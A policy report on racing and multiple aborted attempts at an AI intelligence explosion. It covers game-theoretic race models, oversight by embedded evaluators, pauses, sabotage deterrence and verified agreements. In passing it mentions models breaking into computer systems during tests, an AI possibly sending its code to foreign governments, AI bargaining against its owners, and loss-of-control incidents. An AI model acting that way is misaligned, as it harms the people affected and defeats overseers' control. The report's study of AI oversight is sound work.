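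The players also argued about whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage, the question on which Bostrom and Hanson disagree. Players who believed the advantage would last recommended a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or acting against the Chinese programme. Players who worried more about safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

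In a real crisis, officials who believed that the first project would win everything might therefore try to stop a rival's attempt, even if they were wrong. The six sessions can't show how likely that is, because the players had two hours, no real weapons and no voters, and the scenario gave them a Chinese deadline of 12 months.

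## How the risks of several attempts differ from those of one

Several attempts at an intelligence explosion would create more chances for disaster than one, and competition would probably make each project less careful. But having several attempts would also make it less likely that one company or government ends up with all the power. Which is riskier overall depends largely on whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and whether the projects learn from each other's mistakes.

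### Four risks compared

Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. The table compares this risk with three others.

| Risk | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One chance of failure and less reason to hurry, but nobody else able to step in | More chances of failure and more haste, but another project may notice or contain the problem |
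| Concentration of power | High, since the owner has no rival | Lower if the projects finish close together, nearly as high if the first is far ahead |
| Conflict between states | Excluded states may attack before the project finishes | States may misjudge who is ahead, and there are more targets |
| Misuse or theft | One system to guard, and a great prize for a thief | More systems to guard, but each theft gives a smaller advantage |

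A single project carries a risk of abuse of power even if a democracy owns it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

They also see reasons to doubt that a state would go to war to stop a rival's AI programme. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack may not destroy the programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. But a state might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Secrecy makes such an attack less likely, but it could also lead two states to go to war, each expecting to win, because AI is hard to count, unlike missiles.

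Several projects also give thieves more targets. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that teams in a hurry find it harder to prevent unauthorised or accidental use of their systems. An AI might also start another attempt itself. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose.

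### Why competing teams take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain how competition makes AI more dangerous. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

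A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when *μ* is large, so a team then gains little by dropping its precautions. When *μ* is small, dropping them lets a team overtake almost anyone.

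Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which comes to *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

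*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety of only 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. A team in a field of five suffers from its own recklessness only when it wins, one time in five, but a cut in precautions improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a field of two.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The risks of disaster below come from those formulas, with *e* = 1.

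| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind. The average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Extra teams reduce the risk only when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

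In this model the first AI decides the outcome, so a losing team can't cause a disaster later. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption for two states. In their version, safety also depends on the loser's precautions, as it would if both states ran dangerous tests. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because they slow it down while its rival gets part of the benefit. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions count equally, their formula gives 55 per cent of the safety it gives when only the winner's count (unless it reaches the cap of complete safety). Race models that stop at the first AI may therefore understate the danger of several attempts.

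*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI would leave them worse off on average. Merging projects helps in only some of the situations the paper studies.

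### Whether secrecy makes a race safer

The 2013 model suggests that secret attempts may be safer than open ones when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on luck. In their version the better performer doesn't always win. The first state's probability of winning is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety, and *m* is how decisive a small lead is. With *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and with *m* = 50 it wins 99 per cent. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. If luck matters a lot, cutting precautions gains a state little, and two states that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete.

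They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. That describes today's AI fairly well, and the leading companies are close in capability, so this model gives some support to keeping capabilities private.

The missile race of the 1950s shows the opposite danger, that secrecy can make a state race against a lead that doesn't exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, when it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, though it concerns how many weapons a state built more than how carefully it built them.

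Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, make a stronger case for openness. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research without a government requiring it, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a related argument about countries, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

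In the middle range, restraint depends on each firm knowing that its rival would notice a speed-up and race in response. Hidden progress weakens that threat, because a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's equations imply how long progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. The illustration below uses invented inputs: safety advances at half the top speed of development, a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 49 per cent and cuts its rival's by 26 per cent, and firms discount future profits at 20 per cent a year.

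| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, because the firms race anyway |
| 6% | About 5 months |
| 10% | About 28 months |
| 20% | Any length |

Firms could therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their unreleased systems. But the model assumes that a system does no harm and earns no profit until its release. In an intelligence explosion, the unreleased system would be doing the research and might be the most dangerous in existence, so keeping it hidden could do more damage than the table suggests.

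The models' conclusions about secrecy differ partly because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close can lead a team to rush, while learning that a rival is holding back makes it safer to hold back too. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, which is more realistic for development that takes years. If an attempt lasted only a few weeks, a rival would have little time to respond, and the situation would be closer to the 2013 model, in which each team chooses only once.

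*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players took account of their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This suggests that the third or fourth project to start may be more reckless than the first, although the players were not running AI companies.

The risk probably also depends on how hostile the rivals are. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap between leader and follower raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are milder rivals.

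### Five attempts with a 10 per cent risk each

Race models describe how much risk each project takes, but the total risk also depends on how those risks combine. As an illustration not drawn from these studies, suppose that five projects make one attempt each, one after another, and that each attempt on its own has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster so bad that no further attempts follow.

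| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| The five risks are independent | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
| All five would fail or all five would succeed | The first attempt decides | 10% |
| Each attempt halves the risk of the next | 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × 0.99375 | 18% |

A 10 per cent risk can mean that nobody knows whether current safety methods work and there is one chance in ten that they don't. In that case, five attempts are no more dangerous than one, because the first would show whether the methods work. It can also mean that the methods usually work but fail one time in ten, through a bad training run or a careless decision, in which case every attempt adds to the danger.

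Today's leading developers use the same general method and share suppliers and some staff, which suggests that they would often fail together. In 2026, for example, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during tests. But the developers differ in how well they guard their models, how closely they monitor them and how soon they restart after an incident, which makes their risks more independent.

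The real figure is probably in between. If half of the 10 per cent comes from a flaw that all five projects share and the rest is independent, the total risk is about 28 per cent.

The evidence that companies learn from their mistakes is also mixed. OpenAI's Astra behaved better in security tests than an older model, but the company had another incident soon after its summer pause. Both examples concern one company learning from its own mistakes, which is easier than learning from a rival's.

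A second project can learn from the first only if the first finishes, or visibly goes wrong, while the second can still change course. The leading companies are a few months apart, so attempts lasting several months would overlap. The 18 per cent figure therefore fits attempts years apart better than a close race.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

An attempt that failed without causing a catastrophe could make the next one safer by alarming people. The incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some of their work. Fudenberg and Koh mention that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. In their model, with the invented figures above, two firms that believed the yearly risk was 4 per cent would race, but they could hold back if an accident convinced both that it was 10 per cent.

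An attempt that stalls harmlessly could have the opposite effect. If it lowered the same firms' estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, restraint would collapse. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in making AI safe could produce such complacency. They compare this with the way states have come to act as if nuclear deterrence will work forever because there has been no nuclear war so far. A stall is especially hard to interpret, because the behaviour of an AI that never became powerful enough to escape is little evidence of what a more powerful one would do.

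Only people who know about a secret failure can learn from it. The British learned of their mistake about graphite from the Americans, but the Germans never found out about theirs. In the example of the five attempts, suppose that an attempt halves the next one's risk only if it is public, and that the first and third are secret. The risks are then 10, 10, 5, 5 and 2.5 per cent, and the total chance of disaster rises from 18 to 29 per cent.

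Even a secret failure can speed up the next attempt, because the staff, weights and chips remain, as they did after the halts of 2026. Eth and Davidson thought an attempt could make its software thirty times as efficient before it stalled. A successor with the weights and code could then start from that level of efficiency.

Many more chips may also be available by the time somebody tries again. If a project's compute grew two and a half times during a year's pause, in line with the recent trend, and its rate of progress rose with the square root of its compute, a doubling of efficiency that took four months before the pause would take about two and a half months after it. A rival could rent the data centres of a company that had given up. The people overseeing the second attempt would have less time to react, even if they knew more.

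These effects could outweigh the lessons. If each failed attempt raised the risk of the next by half instead of halving it, the five risks would be 10, 15, 22.5, 34 and 51 per cent, and the total chance of disaster would be 81 per cent. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Publishing what went wrong while guarding the weights would keep most of the benefit and avoid some of the harm, though a detailed account of a failure may also help others go faster.

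### One power or several

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that describes the Foresight Institute's funding for decentralised AI, argues that people too readily assume one controlled project would be safest. Whoever ran it could permanently lock in their own values, and so much power would attract ruthless people inside the organisation. A single organisation would also probably put less effort than a whole field into looking for deceptive behaviour in its AI. Rivals that expected it to take over might attack first.

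The essay doesn't claim that several powers would necessarily be better than one. It accepts that several powers have their own dangers, including the spread of AI that helps people make biological weapons and the constant possibility of one power trying to take over. It also points out that concentrated rule has often gone with totalitarianism. That history is a reasonable warning, but those governments were made up of people, and their rulers needed many others to cooperate.

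A reader of the essay pointed out that having more AI systems raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is misaligned. With five systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of misalignment, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 41 per cent, and the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, having five systems is much worse than having one. If the well-aligned systems can contain one or two misaligned ones, so that a catastrophe takes at least three, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 0.9 per cent.

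The reader also thought that people might decide the outcome of a conflict between two AI systems, even if they could not control or defeat either alone. Such help would come too late if the bad system had already attacked successfully, as it might in the polarity problem, and would be unreliable if the systems had similar flaws.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a failure that can happen without an attack. In one of his stories, companies hand more and more of their management to AI because automated firms outcompete the others. The firms come to trade mainly with each other, in ways too fast and complicated for people to follow. They eventually use up resources people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No single system plans this, and if one company withdraws, another takes its place.

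Critch's story suggests that several AIs can be dangerous together even if each one obeys its owner. The companies may be unable to stop, because an owner who slows down loses to one who doesn't. One objection is that obedient and very capable AI systems should warn their owners in time and help them reach an agreement. The story is therefore most convincing if competition moves faster than people can negotiate, or if the owners can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

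AI might help with the problem of trust. The Foresight essay mentions work by Critch and colleagues on programs that read each other's code. Programs that can verify how each other will respond may be able to cooperate where people would not dare to. To use this approach, companies and states would have to reveal a lot about their systems, and current models are far harder to read than a short program. AI systems that became good at bargaining could also make deals against their owners' interests, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario.

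Several projects are also harder to stop than one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were probably never close to an intelligence explosion, but even a handful of serious ones makes stopping them all much less certain. If each of five projects had an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying a call to stop, the chance that all five would obey would be only 59 per cent. Any project that carried on would probably be among the least cautious, and it would then have fewer competitors.

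## What governing several attempts would require

If an intelligence explosion came as several attempts, a government would have to watch more than one project and be ready to act more than once. Its rules would have to take effect for each project separately, cover AI systems that never leave the company, and stay in force after a project halts. As of December 2026, only parts of such rules exist, and outsiders rely on AI companies' consent for most of what they can see inside the companies.

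### What should trigger the rules

The simplest trigger for a rule is the release of a model, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules tied to public release don't address the risks of automated AI research. A trigger based on the size of training runs would have the same weakness. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a rule triggered by such growth would have missed it.

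The share of research that AI does is more closely related to the danger, but it depends heavily on the definition. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's research, while AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent would have been passed long before under the broader definition but still far off under the narrower one. One researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the explosion people worry about.

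It also matters who decides whether a project has crossed a threshold. METR questioned Anthropic's judgement that it was still below its own threshold in August. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A threshold that the company itself interprets may therefore trigger no action while outsiders are still arguing about whether it has been crossed.

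With several attempts, unlike with just one, regulators would have to choose whether a rule applies to the leading companies or to every company whose AI passes a fixed level. A rule for the leaders would miss a company that starts its own attempt a year later with AI that is good enough but no longer the best. A fixed level would catch that company, but the rule would cover more and more companies over time, because open-weight models reach any given level about half a year after the leaders. It would probably work best to cover only companies that pass a fixed level and also have a minimum amount of compute, since somebody who downloads a capable model still needs chips to do much research with it.

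### The proposals of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September, contains the most detailed set of proposals. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

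Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because an explosion would outrun normal policymaking, and they estimate its speed in a supplement. They assume that AI does all the research and that nothing else holds it back, use average estimates of how much progress past research effort has produced, and start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. After some 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a doubling takes about 12 days. A company reporting to its regulator every three months would cover less than one doubling per report at first and at least seven by the end. The estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three research fields behind them, the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade.

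The first group of proposals would let governments see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies would report standard figures on how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending between people and compute. They would also have to explain how they decide to give an AI system a bigger role inside the company. Independent auditors could examine systems before companies use them internally, or could work permanently inside a company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

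The second group would slow or stop the work. It includes limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and a requirement to run some research on networks with no outside connection. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper, calls the limit on capability increases a "speed limit". For relations between countries, Chan and colleagues suggest sharing incident reports, developing tools to verify agreements, and making clear whether and how a state would deter another from scaling up automated research.

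The paper treats an intelligence explosion mostly as one process and does not sort its proposals by type of attempt. The table below is this report's assessment of how well each proposal would work in three difficult cases.

| Proposal | Secret attempt | Foreign attempt | Aborted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on research automation | Weak, since an owner who hides the attempt can file false figures | Works only if the other country has a similar rule and shares the results | Useful if the duty to report continues after the halt |
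| Embedded auditors | Strong inside a known company, no help at an unknown site | Needs the other government's consent | Strong, since auditors can see whether the work has really stopped |
| Speed limits | Weak, since unreleased models can exceed the limit unseen | Hold back only the countries that adopt them | Little effect until the project restarts |
| Shutdown options | Work only after somebody finds the data centre | Need the other government to give the order | Stop the computing but leave the weights and code |
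| Incident sharing | Some help, since victims can report what the owner conceals | Fairly easy to agree on, since both sides benefit from warnings | Strong, since others can learn why the project stopped |
| Clear rules of deterrence | No effect on an attempt that nobody has noticed | The main purpose | A reason to stop, if rivals will believe that the project has stopped |
| Verification tools | Weak at sites that nobody has declared | The main purpose | Can show that chips are idle, but not that every copy of the model is gone |

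Embedded auditors work best against the most plausible kind of secrecy, in which a known company hides how fast its work is progressing. They would not find an unknown site, but intelligence agencies already look for such places. Deterrence is the only measure in the table that works against a foreign attempt without the foreign government's cooperation.

When there are several projects, a speed limit can keep the followers from catching up. Suppose no company may improve its best AI by more than two points a month on a capability index, and the second company is six points behind the first. If both move at the limit, the gap never closes, so the second company has a good reason to oppose the rule or cheat. A ceiling that rises by two points a month for everyone would let the second company catch up while the first waited. Followers would accept that more easily, but it would also bring more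 companies to the most dangerous level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's paper for Forethought, lists both monthly speed limits and enforced pauses at set levels of capability, without choosing between them.

Incident sharing could fail because there are too many incidents. Olson (2026) mentions in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider a problem. Most are not known to have done any harm. If companies shared every case, the few that mattered would be hard to find, so the companies would need to agree on which kinds of incident to report quickly.

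Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing research everywhere except at a company it favours. That would reduce several attempts to one, chosen by the government, and bring the dangers of concentrated power.

### Which laws reach unreleased models

Existing laws only partly cover companies' internal use of AI. Chan and colleagues write that mandatory reporting frameworks either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators a company must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI.

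SB 53 goes furthest towards covering internal use. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which could help expose a secret attempt. But it doesn't require developers to report how much of the research AI is doing, and an attempt that lasted two months could begin and end between two summaries.

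New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect only on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 usually allows 15 days. But incident reports are of limited use for detecting an attempt, because an intelligence explosion could go on for some time without an incident.

In the European Union, most duties under the AI Act begin when a developer puts a general-purpose model on the market, and earlier research and development is exempt. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing a set amount of training compute, or of learning that it will, so officials may hear about a large model before its release. The Act's preamble also suggests that a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product the company sells. A model that designs the next commercial model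 might meet that description, but the company could dispute it. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, which gives more detail on managing risks, but the code is voluntary.

None of these laws lets an American or European official inspect a laboratory in China. They also work slowly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit came four months after the attack, which is longer than some attempts might last.

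### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Voluntary promises fill some of the gaps. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that companies would police themselves. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but not legal action.

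Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than that. On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depended on their findings.

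Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand about its systems.

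OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that they can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

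In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. His assessment seems fair as of December, when Anthropic had largely done what it promised with one evaluator and OpenAI had made a weaker start with four.

Internal messages would be very useful for detecting an attempt, because a company can choose which test results to hand over but would struggle to edit thousands of casual conversations in which staff mention that AI now runs the experiments. Interviews limited to staff the company approves have the same weakness as test results it selects, since a company hiding an attempt would approve people who didn't know about it.

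METR is the only organisation on both companies' lists. It could therefore compare two attempts and notice if both companies were making the same mistake, something neither company could do alone. It would also know which company was ahead, and if that leaked, it could make the race worse.

Auditors may also struggle to keep up. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, Mother Jones reports. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. A real attempt at an intelligence explosion would produce far more material, and the best AI for checking it might come from the company under investigation.

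### The pause problem

A government or an auditor that finds a dangerous attempt may want it to stop, and the company may even agree. But the company pays for stopping with its lead. If the leader is *L* months ahead, stops for *P* months, and the follower meanwhile moves at *v* times its earlier pace, the remaining lead is

*L* − *vP*

If a developer leads a rival by three months, a six-week pause uses up half of that lead when the rival works at its usual pace, and all of it when the rival's own AI has doubled that pace. A leader that pauses for longer than its lead time falls behind unless its rivals pause too.

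A company can pause without losing its lead only until the nearest rival still working catches up, so the pause can last longer if that rival joins. Suppose a company has three competitors that are two, four and seven months behind. It can stop for two months by itself, for four if the nearest competitor also stops, and for seven if the second does too. On public scores in 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones, so a pause by all the American developers might last about half a year before a Chinese developer caught up. Theft of the leader's model weights would eliminate that lead.

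In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for one company, because pausing may achieve nothing if it hands the lead to a less careful competitor. But when several companies are close together, none of them has a significant lead, so a rule like this would not stop any of them.

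OpenAI has a similar clause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recalls that in 2025 the company allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. One careless developer could therefore lead more careful ones to loosen their rules. Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November shows that a company may still stop when its policy doesn't require it to, but the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

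In an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 employees from every leading American AI company asked governments to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages in support. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. They all work for American companies, so the letter is not evidence of what Chinese developers would accept.

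Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, favour a milder form of pacing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that the government set thresholds at which automated research becomes seriously risky. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. It would lose less than in a full stop because its staff would still have work and it would still serve its customers. But its rivals would still gain ground in the research it had given up. One of the plan's five criteria is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage careful developers and countries, which is hard to meet unless the thresholds apply to everybody. Fist and Khan are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

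Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time for managing risks. By the formula above, a lead of 12 months instead of six would double how long American companies could pause together without losing the lead. But China might see the effort as a bid for dominance and refuse to stop when asked.

People also disagree about when to use a lead. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to slow down sharply later. In lectures published as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and easily as they can. The opposing argument is that developers who use up their lead now won't have it later, when AI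 is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. Christiano's view seems stronger if companies use the time for preparations that make later pauses possible, such as better security, and weaker if they just wait.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a foreign rival won't stop its attempt, a state might threaten to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of such threats. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

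Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from a state that makes a bid for dominance through AI. Its rivals fear that it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, or that it may lose control of its AI and harm them too. They will therefore try to sabotage the project before it finishes, first by spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Because every state expects this sabotage, none should make a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would lead to which response and build data centres away from cities.

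In such a world, an intelligence explosion might well come as several aborted attempts. But the threat works only against an attempt that somebody notices in time, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Nuclear deterrence depends on missiles and explosions that are hard to mistake for anything else, while a software intelligence explosion could happen in data centres that have been running for years. In the rough illustration given earlier, outsiders had about a one in six chance of noticing a hidden use of a known site within three months, and a government that believed this might risk the attempt.

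States would also raise more false alarms if they had several projects to watch. Suppose a state monitors ten foreign projects, one of which is making an attempt. Its agencies recognise a real attempt 80 per cent of the time and mistake an ordinary project for one 10 per cent of the time. On average they would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false. If the state attacked a harmless data centre because of a false alarm, it could start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

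Even a well-aimed attack might achieve little. A cyberattack that ruins a training run destroys only the work done since the last saved copy, which was three days' work in Anthropic's February rollback. To cause a long delay, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly or destroy buildings, and each step would make retaliation more likely. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would go that far against a nuclear power. If rivals share those doubts, the threat of attack won't deter them, and if a state attacks anyway, it could start a war. It is also unclear who should be held responsible for an attempt by a private company whose government may know little about it.

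Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are probably right that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. That is a good reason to adopt Chan and colleagues' narrower proposal that governments clarify in advance what they would treat as a threat. But it does little to justify relying on sabotage as the main safeguard, particularly against secret attempts.

### Verified agreements and a joint project

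An agreement to slow down raises the same problem of detection, but the two sides can help each other solve it. GovAI describes the goal as agreements to pace progress "without fear of falling behind", which requires each side to see that the other is keeping its word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes several independent kinds of check, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needs to be built and tested.

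To enforce an agreement about intelligence explosions, inspectors would need not only to count chips but also to tell whether each one was serving customers or doing research, ideally without seeing customers' data or the developer's secrets. They would also need a way to look for undeclared chips. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty without inspections, but inspections don't have to be perfect. If each of four independent checks had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all four about 13 per cent of the time.

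The politics were unfavourable to an agreement in late 2026. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* reports that Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A president who sees the contest that way has little reason to accept a tie. Governments can still develop the tools for an agreement before they want one. A RAND strategy, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States invest in verification technology, visibility into computing power at home and abroad, and emergency plans, because nobody knows yet which policy will be best.

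A joint international project would go further and replace the separate attempts with one. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a single institution of many member states, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A project without rivals could pause for as long as it needed, and it would have one set of safety rules and one place to inspect. But the members would still have to check that nobody was making an attempt outside it, so it would need nearly all the verification an agreement needs. It would also concentrate power, and the member states would have to agree on who controls it. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, partly because it was already building its own bomb.

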